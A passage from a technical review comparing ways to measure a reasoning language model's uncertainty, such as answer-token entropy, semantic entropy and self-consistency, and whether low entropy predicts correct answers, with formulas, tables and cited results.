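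Models also tend to make more mistakes later in long outputs. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found this by dividing long answers into pieces that a program could check one by one. A model can make these later mistakes even when the entropy at the first token was low.

Adding the entropy of the later tokens to that of the first may not solve the problem for code. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) computed the entropy at every token of programs that the model OpenCoder wrote for short Python exercises. Programs that failed their tests had only slightly higher average entropy than programs that passed, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Using only the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy did not separate them either. The model often wrote faulty code with little uncertainty. For this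 kind of task, uncertainty is therefore only weakly related to correctness, in addition to the weak relation between the first token's uncertainty and that of the rest.

A better signal could make code generation more accurate. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared full reasoning with an idealised method that always chooses the best of several token budgets. On code generation, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 38.2% accuracy with full reasoning and 51.4% with the idealised method. A real method can't know the best budget in advance, but the difference shows that longer reasoning is not always better for code.

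Wang and colleagues suggest asking a small model whether the reasoning so far is sufficient and measuring the probability of its reply. This replaces the long answer with a one-token answer, which avoids the chain-rule problem. But the small model would need to be able to judge sufficiency, which for code may be almost as hard as writing the program. *IUQ* (2026) takes a related approach to long factual texts. It computes entropy on short answers to questions about individual claims, because measures based on token probabilities become less effective as the output gets longer.

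### Tool calls and agents

A tool call is a line of code that a model writes to make other software do something, such as look up the weather. Wang and colleagues tested EAT on questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard that need only one round of calls. For each question, they added the tools from five other questions as distractors. The model had to answer with a list of calls in square brackets, so they used "[" as the prefix. The next token is then the start of a function's name.

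That token covers only part of the decision. Two functions named get_weather and get_time, for example, might well share a first token, and the values passed to a function always come later.

The trial was a poor test of any of this. The model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, could usually produce the right call very early in its reasoning, and reasoning for longer did not obviously help. Most of its errors were in formatting, such as leaving out the quotation marks around a date, and further reasoning sometimes fixed these and sometimes made them worse. Wang and colleagues saw some relationship between a steady EAT and correct calls in the examples they plotted. They claim no advantage for EAT here, since a user would do better to turn reasoning off.

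Reasoning matters much more when a model has to take many steps. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested several stopping methods on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model searches for a product and buys it. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 43.0% of tasks with full reasoning and 13.2% with none. When a second model computed EAT to decide when to stop, it succeeded in 33.2%, using about 2,370 reasoning tokens per task instead of 5,950. One fixed limit on reasoning length did slightly better, at 35.3% with 1,800 tokens.

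The format of the actions may be part of the reason. In WebShop, the model writes "search" or "click" and then, in brackets, what to search for or click on. Once the next action is clearly a click, the first token is settled even though the choice of product is still open. Using a second model could also have lowered the success rate, and these figures don't separate the two effects.

The result was better in ScienceWorld, a text-based environment for simple science experiments. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used about a fifth fewer reasoning tokens with EAT than with full reasoning. It succeeded in 49.2% of tasks with EAT and 47.1% with full reasoning, a difference within the margin of error.

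## One reading compared with many sampled answers

Researchers can measure a reasoning model's uncertainty by sampling many answers in two ways. They can keep one reasoning trace and redraw only the answer, or they can have the model start again from the question and write a new trace each time. EAT can replace the first method and takes less compute, but it can miss most of the uncertainty that the second method measures.

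### Within-trace and across-trace uncertainty

Within-trace uncertainty is how much the answer varies between rollouts from the same reasoning trace, which Wang and colleagues measure with 128 rollouts after each paragraph. Across-trace uncertainty is how much it varies when the model reasons from scratch each time.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency, the best-known method that samples a new reasoning trace for each answer. The model works through the same question several times, and the method selects the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. Self-consistency was designed to improve answers, but how the sampled answers split also shows how uncertain the model is.

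An identity connects the two kinds of uncertainty. If x is the question, R the trace and A the answer, then

H(A | x) = E[H(A | x, R)] + I(A; R | x)

The left side is the across-trace uncertainty. The first term on the right is the within-trace uncertainty, averaged over the traces the model might write. The last term is the mutual information between trace and answer, which is how much seeing the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average. The identity is a rearrangement of the definition of mutual information, so it holds for any model.

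Suppose half of a model's traces end in 7 and half in 9. After any one trace, all rollouts give the same answer, so the within-trace uncertainty and every EAT reading taken there with a suitable prefix are zero. But a user who asks the question again is equally likely to get 7 or 9, so the across-trace uncertainty is 0.69 nats. All of this uncertainty is mutual information, which cannot be measured from a single trace.

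| How the model's traces end | Average within-trace | Mutual information | Across-trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half firmly in 7, half firmly in 9 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Half favouring 7 by three to one, half favouring 9 by three to one | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| All undecided between 7 and 9 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

All three models answer 7 half of the time, so a user who asked each one once could not tell them apart. EAT would be zero for the first model and 0.69 for the last.

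Mutual information can't be negative, so the average within-trace uncertainty is never larger than the across-trace uncertainty. The uncertainty after a single trace can still be larger if that trace leaves the model's answer distribution unusually spread out.

Within-trace uncertainty is the natural quantity for deciding when to stop reasoning, since an answer given now would come from the current trace. Across-trace uncertainty can add a lot of information about whether to trust that answer. The model that answers 7 on half its attempts and 9 on the other half is right at most half of the time, even though its EAT is zero on every attempt. However, across-trace uncertainty is a single number for the whole question, so it can't show which of two attempts is right. A score computed from one trace could in principle do that.

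Agreement across fresh traces does not prove that an answer is right either, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied this failure in long answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a model kept repeating an answer, other models of similar size disagreed with it more if the answer was wrong. Detecting such mistakes therefore required comparing models, which neither kind of resampling does.

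Self-consistency samples one answer from each reasoning trace, so it measures the total uncertainty across traces but can't separate the uncertainty within each trace from the variation between traces. Separating them requires several answers from each of several traces. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* has data of this kind.

### Ways to turn sampled answers into a number

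The simplest measure is the number of different answers among K rollouts. Wang and colleagues use it as an alternative to EAT. But the count ignores how often each answer appears. If 127 of 128 rollouts agree, the count is 2, the same as for an even split between two answers.

Entropy takes into account how often each answer appears. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) describes the standard version, which finds each answer's share of the N sampled responses and computes the Shannon entropy of those shares. The 127-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.05 nats, and the even split has 0.69. In that paper, each response also had a different prompt, meant to bring out a different reasoning strategy, so the entropy reflects the changes of prompt as well as the model's own randomness.

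In *Think or Not?*, Yong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoid random sampling. For multiple-choice questions, they use the next-token probabilities after a prompt for the answer, much as EAT does with a prefix. For mathematics, they close the trace and add a prompt that ends by opening an answer box. A program then searches the likely continuations, following each until it closes the box, up to a limit of ten tokens. It multiplies the token probabilities along each path, keeps the five most probable answers and computes the entropy over them. Wang and colleagues describe this as a beam search.

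The search can distinguish 12 from 17 even when both begin with the same token, which EAT cannot do, but it leaves out every answer outside the top five. Suppose a model gave all thousand possible AIME answers equal probability, so that the true entropy was 6.91 nats. The top five answers would have an entropy of 1.61 nats if their probabilities were rescaled to add up to 1. The formula in *Think or Not?* shows no rescaling, and without it the five terms add up to only 0.03 nats, which would suggest near certainty. This case is extreme, but it shows that a low value is reliable only if the five answers hold most of the probability.

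### Semantic entropy

Counts and frequencies both require a rule for when two answers are the same. In mathematics, software can check that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal. Ordinary sentences are harder, and semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced, was designed for them. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
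3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

In the second step, a smaller language model judges whether two answers imply each other, given the question. If each implies the other, they go into the same group. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, these judgements were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

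In their example, a model names the capital of France. If it answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats, and grouping the answers by meaning makes no difference. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy is 0.33 because the two Paris answers count as one.

Kuhn and colleagues also compared semantic entropy with a plain count of the groups, using ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an early open model. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 1.9 distinct answers when it was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. The count alone was a useful predictor of correctness, but semantic entropy, which also uses the answers' probabilities, was better. The AUROC was 0.79 for the count and 0.83 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, and 0.66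 and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage.

The result also depends on the sampling temperature. Kuhn and colleagues got the highest AUROC on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5, because lower temperatures gave too little variety and higher ones made the answers less accurate. EAT uses the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't require choosing a temperature.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method more widely, on 30 combinations of models and tasks, again with ten answers per question. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the wordings. A version for services that don't reveal probabilities used only the frequencies of the answers and did about as well as the full method.

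The grouping can wrongly separate compatible answers. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama model sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The program put these in separate groups and so treated the model as uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues also note that their method is not suited to errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

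Researchers can group answers by meaning whether they sample those answers from one reasoning trace or generate a new trace for each. Semantic entropy measures within-trace uncertainty in the first case and across-trace uncertainty in the second. The models in both of these studies answered without a separate reasoning trace, so the choice did not arise. Resampling whole responses from a reasoning model generates a new trace each time, so semantic entropy computed over those responses measures across-trace uncertainty.

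### Why a few samples underestimate variety

A small sample tends to make a model look more certain than it is. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, so the true entropy is 0.69 nats. With two samples, the answers agree half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and differ half the time, which gives 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value. The entropy of K sampled answers also can't exceed ln K, so eight samples give an estimate of at most 2.08 nats, however many different answers the model could give.

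McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured this bias for semantic entropy in five models, treating estimates from 100 samples, weighted by the model's probabilities, as the true values. Estimates based on the frequencies in ten samples, the usual number, were too low on average. They also calculated that ten samples should miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four, if the second most common meaning is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent as the first, and so on.

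Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. One solution, the Good–Turing estimate, looks at how many species appeared only once. If n samples fall into k groups and f of the groups have a single member, the estimated total number of groups is

k n / (n − f)

For ten answers in four groups, two of them with a single member, this gives an estimate of 4 × 10 / 8 = 5 meanings, so one is probably missing. McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with another based on how similar the answers are to correct the entropy. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, the mean squared error fell from 1.79 to 0.69 on biomedical questions, many of which have several acceptable answers. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), which presents a related correction, reports the largest gains at the smallest sample sizes.

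This kind of correction does little in the case that matters most for early exit, when all ten answers agree. No group then has only one member, so the Good–Turing estimate is one group with none missing. The model may still be able to give rarer answers that don't appear in the sample.

An early-exit rule can also go wrong at each of its many checks. Suppose a model gives one answer in 80% of rollouts and another in 20% throughout ten paragraphs of reasoning. After each paragraph, a program draws K new rollouts and stops the reasoning if they all agree.

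| Rollouts per check (K) | Chance that one check is unanimous | Chance of stopping within ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 84% |
| 16 | 2.8% | 25% |
| 32 | 0.08% | 0.8% |

With eight rollouts, the program will probably stop too early, and the user will get the less common answer a fifth of the time. EAT doesn't depend on which answers happen to be sampled. Its error arises because it covers only the next token and leaves out the rest of the answer, so repeating the reading doesn't reduce it.

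### Unique-answer counts on MATH-500

Wang and colleagues' comparison fits this calculation. They used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with a limit of 10,000 reasoning tokens. After each paragraph, the program counted the distinct answers among 8, 16 or 32 rollouts and stopped once the count was at most 1, 2 or 3. They averaged each result over 64 random draws.

With eight rollouts, the program underestimated the number of answers, stopped too early and did worse than the other methods. The counts worked well only with 16 or more rollouts. With 32, stopping worked very well if we ignore the tokens spent on the rollouts. Including those tokens makes the total far too high for a method meant to save computation. Even a single rollout took more than 50 times as long as an EAT reading.

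To compare the two methods using similar amounts of compute, Wang and colleagues also plotted counts from 32 rollouts taken only once every 64 paragraphs. At that spacing, a model could settle on an answer just after one check and write more than 60 paragraphs before the next. A program can check EAT after every paragraph with the same amount of compute.

The results support replacing within-trace sampling with EAT for early stopping. They don't show how closely the two agree as measures of uncertainty, because Wang and colleagues compared accuracy against tokens used and didn't report how EAT correlates with the entropy of the rollouts.

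### The likelihood of a five-token answer

A cheaper alternative is to generate one short answer and see how probable the model found it. Yang and colleagues proposed a confidence score of this kind for early exit. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, the model ends its reasoning and writes T tokens after "Final answer:", always choosing the most probable one. The score is

Confidence = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T]

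where p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ that of the second given the first, and so on. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, also known as the length-normalised likelihood. With T = 5 on MATH-500, it performed about as well as EAT for early stopping at both of the smoothing settings they tried. The curves for individual questions were slightly noisier than those for EAT, and each score took five generated tokens where EAT takes one forward pass.

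Wang and colleagues note that the score, on a log scale and without the division by T, is a single-sample estimate of the entropy of the five-token string. The estimate is usually too low because the model always picks the most probable token. It would be correct on average if the model drew tokens at random from its probabilities. For the model that answers 12 half of the time and 17 and 30 a quarter of the time each, the most probable tokens spell 12, so the estimate is 0.69 nats, while the true entropy is 1.04.

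Dividing by the length can also hide uncertainty. Suppose that at one token of a five-token answer, the model gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the other four tokens have a probability of 1. The score is the fifth root of 0.5, or 0.87, which looks fairly confident. In a two-token answer, the same uncertainty would give 0.71. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists this sensitivity to length among the weaknesses of such scores.

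In exchange, the five-token score captures uncertainty that EAT misses. If the choice between 12 and 17 is even and each digit is a separate token, the uncertainty appears only at the second digit, which would lower the score to 0.87. The five-token score still wasn't clearly better on a Qwen-based model, which splits numbers this way. This suggests that uncertainty on MATH-500 usually either appears at the first token or disappears at about the same time as first-token uncertainty. Formatting could also be part of the reason, since it uses up some of the five tokens. The comparison covers only one model and one benchmark, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

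### First-token confidence on factual questions

In May 2026, Gabriel and Wang published the most detailed comparison of one token with many sampled answers, using models that don't write a reasoning trace. They used 1,000 questions from PopQA, which asks for facts about named people, places and works, and 1,000 from TriviaQA. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B answered every question from memory, and a larger Qwen model judged whether the answers were correct.

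Each model first wrote one answer, always choosing the most probable token. Gabriel and Wang took the 100 most probable candidates for the first token with content, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1 and computed the entropy H. Their score is

First-token confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

The score ranges from 0, when all 100 tokens are equally likely, to 1, when one token has all the probability. Because it decreases linearly as the entropy H rises, ranking answers by highest score gives the same order as ranking them by lowest entropy, and the AUROC is the same.

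For comparison, each model wrote ten more answers at a temperature of 0.7. Semantic agreement is the share of these that mean the same as the original answer, judged as for semantic entropy. Gabriel and Wang also measured agreement on the exact wording and on the first word alone, and asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the mean AUROC over the three models.

| Score | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA | Overall |
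|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Semantic agreement | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement on exact wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Agreement on first word | 11 | 0.802 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence had the highest AUROC in five of the six combinations of model and question set. In the sixth, Qwen on TriviaQA, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.002 higher. First-token confidence had a statistically significant lead over semantic agreement in only three of the six, so Gabriel and Wang conclude that it matches semantic agreement and don't claim that it is better in every case.

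First-token confidence and first-word agreement are both based only on how the answer begins, but first-token confidence was significantly better in all six combinations. This is probably because ten samples give only a rough estimate of the probabilities. An agreement score based on ten samples can take only eleven values, from 0 to 10 out of 10, so right and wrong answers often get the same score. Semantic agreement has the same limitation, and a larger sample might have narrowed the gap.

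First-token confidence and semantic agreement are correlated, so Gabriel and Wang also combined the two scores in a simple statistical model to test whether the sampled answers added any information. This raised the AUROC by 0.021 on average over first-token confidence alone. The largest gain was 0.045, for Mistral on TriviaQA, where the correlation was also lowest. These gains are small given that they require generating ten extra answers and grouping them.

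Gabriel and Wang also checked whether the score was just a proxy for answer length, since wrong answers tend to be longer. After they controlled for correctness, the correlation with length almost vanished on PopQA. On TriviaQA, a weak correlation of about −0.18 remained for Llama and Mistral.

Semantic agreement differs slightly from semantic entropy because it ignores how the non-matching samples are divided. If five of ten samples match the main answer, the agreement is 0.5 whether the other five all give one rival answer or five different ones. The entropy would be 0.69 nats in the first case and 1.50 in the second. The study therefore shows that, on short factual answers, the entropy of one token can match a measure similar to semantic entropy.

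These results do not necessarily apply to reasoning models. Without a trace, the first token and the sampled answers both reflect the same distribution. In a reasoning model, answers sampled from fresh traces also reflect differences between the traces, which the mutual information between trace and answer measures and a single reading leaves out. The type of answer matters too, because the first token of a name often identifies the person or place, whereas the first digit of a number may fit many different answers.

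### The missing comparison on reasoning models

No published study seems to have compared the AUROC of EAT with that of semantic entropy on reasoning models. Wang and colleagues do not report an AUROC for correctness or a comparison with semantic entropy.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It tested ordinary token entropy and semantic entropy on two Llama models. The token entropy score was the highest entropy of any token within the answer for trivia, and of any token in the whole response for problems from MATH, the source of MATH-500.

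| Questions | Model | Token entropy (AUROC) | Semantic entropy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.938 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.842 | 0.810 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.782 | 0.852 |
| MATH | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.689 | 0.793 |

Token entropy did better than semantic entropy on trivia, as in Gabriel and Wang's study, but clearly worse on mathematics. This would be expected if much of the uncertainty in mathematics lies in the working, since a model that solves the problem again may take a different route and reach a different answer. But the token score may have been a poor measure, because the highest entropy in a long solution could easily fall on a choice between "So" and "Therefore". EAT with a prefix largely avoids this problem. Obeso and colleagues did not measure entropy at the start of the final answer, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

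A fair test on a reasoning model would compare EAT with semantic entropy computed both from rollouts of the same trace and from fresh traces. If EAT performed worse than the same-trace version, the first token's entropy would be missing information contained in the rest of the answer. If EAT matched the same-trace version but performed worse than the fresh-trace version, the missing information would lie in the differences between traces, and reading more tokens of the answer would not recover it.

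## Whether low entropy predicts a correct answer

When EAT is low, the model assigns most of the probability to one way of starting its answer. On questions that the model can usually solve, the resulting answer tends to be right. But at the end of a finished reasoning trace, entropy is often about as low for wrong answers as for right ones. In several tests, uncertainty during the reasoning distinguished the two better.

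### Being settled and being right

Suppose the model's whole answer to a multiple-choice question is one of four letters and EAT is 0.1 nats. The most probable letter then has a probability of about 0.98, so Pass@1 is about 0.98 if that letter is correct and at most about 0.02 if it is wrong.

A high reading limits how often the model can be right. If the most probable of the four letters has probability p, then

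H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln 3

This is a form of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. The right-hand side is the entropy when the other three letters share the remaining probability equally, which is the highest entropy possible for a given p. If EAT is 1 nat, p can't exceed about 0.67, so an answer drawn from these probabilities is wrong at least about a third of the time, whichever letter is correct.

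### The evidence from MATH-500

Wang and colleagues rely mainly on curves for individual questions. On questions that the model solves, EAT stabilises as Pass@1 levels off. They also plotted MATH-500 questions that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B was still failing after 10,000 reasoning tokens. On these questions, EAT stayed high and fluctuated a lot, and the rollouts kept giving many different answers. The model had not settled on one answer, so the high EAT would have been a warning.

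Examples like these can't show how often a model settles on a wrong answer, but Wang and colleagues saw something close to this on the open-ended version of GPQA-Diamond. On some questions, Pass@1 started fairly high and then declined, and EAT stabilized only after Pass@1 had peaked.

Wang and colleagues report no AUROC for correctness, and their good results from early stopping are only weak evidence that low entropy predicts a correct answer. A model might settle early on an answer to every question, right on some and wrong on others, and never change it. Stopping when EAT became steady would then save many tokens without lowering accuracy, even though EAT would look the same for right and wrong answers.

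### How a trace makes its own conclusion predictable

The main objection to treating low EAT as a sign of correctness is that a model has usually written down its conclusion, often more than once, by the time it finishes reasoning. If the trace ends with "so the answer is 12", the model only has to repeat the number, and the next token is nearly certain whether or not 12 is correct. EAT would then mostly measure whether the answer matches the trace.

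Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call the effect implicit answer conditioning. They studied it in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one example, the correct measurement is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 both with and without reasoning. The probability it assigns to 3 rises sharply as the reasoning trace converges on that answer, and ends higher than it was without reasoning.

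Welch and colleagues saw an extreme version of the effect when they had Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct reason about and answer 200 questions from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures, and then repeat the task several times with its earlier reasoning and answers still in its context. The first answers carried some uncertainty, but from the second round on, the model gave its answers a probability close to 1. According to the researchers, it had become more likely to repeat its earlier answers without becoming more accurate.

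Normal traces show a weaker form of this effect. The more often the final answer appeared in a trace, the higher its probability at the end, even among wrong answers alone. Confidence tended to be lower after longer traces, so length does not explain the rise.

A correlation with mentions could also arise because models mention an answer more often when they already have good evidence for it. To test this, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which the trace contained the model's final answer. OK-VQA is a set of image questions that require outside knowledge. They masked every mention of the final answer in the trace and recomputed the probabilities of that same answer, so accuracy stayed the same. For comparison, they masked an equal number of random tokens instead.

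The results are scored by prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly the error rate falls as answers are discarded, starting with the least certain. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random.

| Score on OK-VQA | No reasoning | With reasoning | Answer masked | Random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
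| Mean entropy of the answer tokens | 0.481 | 0.071 | 0.329 | 0.137 |

Masking the answer restored most of what reasoning had removed, but on MathVista it raised the ratio for mean entropy only from 0.075 to 0.264, compared with 0.526 without reasoning. Explicit mentions of the answer are therefore a large part of the cause, but not all of it. This makes sense for mathematics, since a trace that ends in "5 + 7 =" makes 12 predictable without stating it.

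Welch and colleagues also measured how confidence changed over the course of MathVista traces. At successive points, they cut off the reasoning, started the answer and computed the probability of the answer the model would eventually give. They then subtracted the probability the model gave that answer with no reasoning. The average curves for right and wrong answers were nearly the same. The procedure resembles taking EAT readings throughout a trace, except that it tracks the probability of one answer instead of the entropy over all answers.

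If every answer gained 0.2 in probability, their ranking would stay the same. But probabilities can't exceed 1, so the scores end up close together near 1. The size of the rise also varies between questions for reasons that have little to do with correctness, such as how often the trace repeats the answer.

### How much reasoning weakens answer entropy

Welch and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, answering directly, with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version of the same model trained to reason. The table gives the rejection ratio for the mean entropy of the answer tokens.

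| Benchmark | Accuracy, Instruct | Accuracy, Thinking | Ratio, Instruct | Ratio, Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (identifying breeds) | 79.3% | 77.2% | 0.735 | 0.086 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9% | 56.0% | 0.510 | 0.065 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level questions) | 38.1% | 56.6% | 0.479 | 0.403 |
| MathVista | 63.6% | 80.3% | 0.413 | −0.056 |

On MathVista, reasoning made the model much more accurate, but its answer entropy no longer helped identify the remaining errors. Agreement between answers from fresh traces became a better predictor, with its score rising from 0.345 to 0.767, so the model's remaining uncertainty appeared in the differences between traces.

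MMMU-Pro-Vision is the most relevant row for EAT because its answers were one token long. The mean entropy of such an answer is the entropy of its first token, which is what EAT measures with a suitable prefix. That entropy kept most of its predictive value after reasoning. However, one-token answers don't guarantee this. When Welch and colleagues prompted InternVL3-9B to reason on the same benchmark, the ratio fell from 0.452 to 0.148, and for Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct it fell from 0.544 to 0.303.

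In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) tested the effect on 1,000 much simpler questions, each asking whether a particular object appeared in a photograph. "Yes" was correct for half of them. Singal averaged the entropy over the answer tokens, which for a yes/no answer should be close to EAT with a prefix, and measured how well this average separated wrong "yes" answers from right ones.

| Model | Questions with a reasoning trace | No clear answer | Wrong "yes" answers | AUROC of answer entropy |
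|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 51 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 100% | 22% | 34 | 0.492 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 99% | 1% | 35 | 0.716 |
| InternVL3-8B | 50% | 1% | 40 | 0.675 |

For the Thinking version of Qwen, answer entropy was no better than chance at detecting errors among "yes" answers. Singal looked only at these because the model is more confident when it answers "yes" than "no", whether or not it is right, which distorts a comparison across both. With both included, the AUROC was 0.554, which is still poor.

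The small number of errors makes these figures imprecise. With 34 wrong "yes" answers and about 400 right ones, an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.1. The drop from 0.899 to 0.492 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between GLM and InternVL3 means little.

Missing answers also complicate the comparison between the two Qwen models. The Thinking version gave no clear answer to 221 of the questions, usually after a long trace that failed to reach a decision, and the AUROC leaves those questions out. They are probably the ones it was least sure about. If so, it sometimes failed to answer when it was uncertain, and the errors that remained were the confident ones. GLM almost always answered, and its answer entropy still helped somewhat to predict whether the answer was correct. Singal suggests that GLM's training encourages it to commit to an answer while it is still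 unsure.

### Whether the collapse depends on difficulty

Singal's results on harder questions are more favourable to answer entropy. HallusionBench contains optical illusions, edited images and charts. On 951 of its questions, answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.662 for the Thinking version of Qwen and 0.627 for the Instruct version, so reasoning did not weaken it. Singal attributes this to the model settling less fully on one answer when a question is difficult.

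In a smaller test on 300 general image questions, the Thinking version's answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.668 for yes/no questions and 0.682 for numeric answers, but 0.467 for free-form answers. So the collapse can also occur with free-form answers, and it doesn't occur with all yes/no questions.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation either. In the tests by Welch and colleagues, the Thinking model was right on about 56% of both OK-VQA and MMMU-Pro-Vision, yet its answer entropy was nearly useless on the first and fairly informative on the second. The kind of error may explain the difference, though neither study tested this. If a model misidentifies an object at the start, it can reason smoothly to a wrong answer. On an expert-level problem, it is more likely to be unsure of the reasoning itself, and some of that uncertainty may remain when it answers.

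These results are weaker evidence about text-only models, which can't misread a picture. Welch and colleagues expect the problem to be especially serious with images, because a reasoning trace can end in a firm conclusion even when the visual evidence is ambiguous. But text models can still misread a question or recall a false fact, and then reason consistently from the mistake.

### Low entropy at the end of wrong traces

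The clearest evidence on text-only models comes from an appendix to Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They took reasoning traces for competition mathematics problems at six levels of difficulty and cut each trace at several points. At each cut, they added a sentence introducing the final answer, sampled eight continuations and computed the entropy of the answers. They show results for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B.

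Feng and colleagues found that entropy fell in much the same way for both models and at every level of difficulty, and that it ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. They therefore left it out of their main search for predictors of correctness. They sampled whole answers, so the result doesn't come from the limits of measuring a single token. A better measurement of the same within-trace uncertainty would also fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

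However, EAT can distinguish a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.9999, while eight samples are too few to do so reliably. Such small differences might carry some information about correctness that Feng and colleagues could not have detected.

Their finding seems to conflict with the high, unsteady readings that Wang and colleagues saw on failed MATH-500 questions, probably because the traces ended differently. Wang and colleagues stopped the reasoning at 10,000 tokens, and a model still failing at that point has often not finished. Feng and colleagues looked at traces up to their end, when the model has usually chosen an answer. If this explanation is right, EAT is better at identifying a model that has not finished reasoning than one that has finished with a wrong answer. A low reading at a natural ending would then be weaker evidence of correctness than the MATH-500 examples suggest.

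### Early confidence and late confidence

*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) examines when confidence is most informative. The researchers had Qwen3-4B solve AIME problems and asked for a trial answer at each break in the reasoning, such as a new paragraph or the word "Wait". They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the trial answer.

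Average confidence separated correct from wrong traces more clearly at early steps than at late ones. Correct traces often reached high confidence quickly. Confidence in wrong traces fluctuated more but also tended to rise, and by the late steps the two groups overlapped. Correct traces averaged about 12,000 tokens and wrong ones more than 25,000, so part of the late overlap may be a selection effect, because the model has finished the easier questions by then and the correct traces still running come from harder ones.

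Hosseini and colleagues used these patterns to design a stopping rule. The patterns also imply that a low EAT is probably better evidence of a correct answer after a short trace than after a long one. Hosseini and colleagues measured probabilities, not entropy, but the two are closely related when one answer dominates.

The confidence models state in words seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked four commercial and open reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models often reported confidence above 85% in answers that were wrong. Their overconfidence grew with the amount of reasoning, especially on questions they answered incorrectly.

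Stated confidence is a different measure from entropy, and the evidence on it is less consistent. Welch and colleagues asked their models whether an answer was correct and computed the probability of "yes". That probability did not rise systematically with reasoning. They also cite earlier work in which slower reasoning improved the calibration of confidence stated in words. Mei and colleagues therefore add some support to the idea that reasoning makes models overconfident, but they don't show this overconfidence in the next-token distribution.

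### Uncertainty over the whole trace

Suppose two traces both end with an EAT of 0.02 nats. In one, the model found an answer in the second paragraph and never changed it. In the other, it switched between three answers for several pages before choosing one. Most people would trust the first trace's answer more. Measures that cover the whole trace can take into account whether the answer changed along the way.

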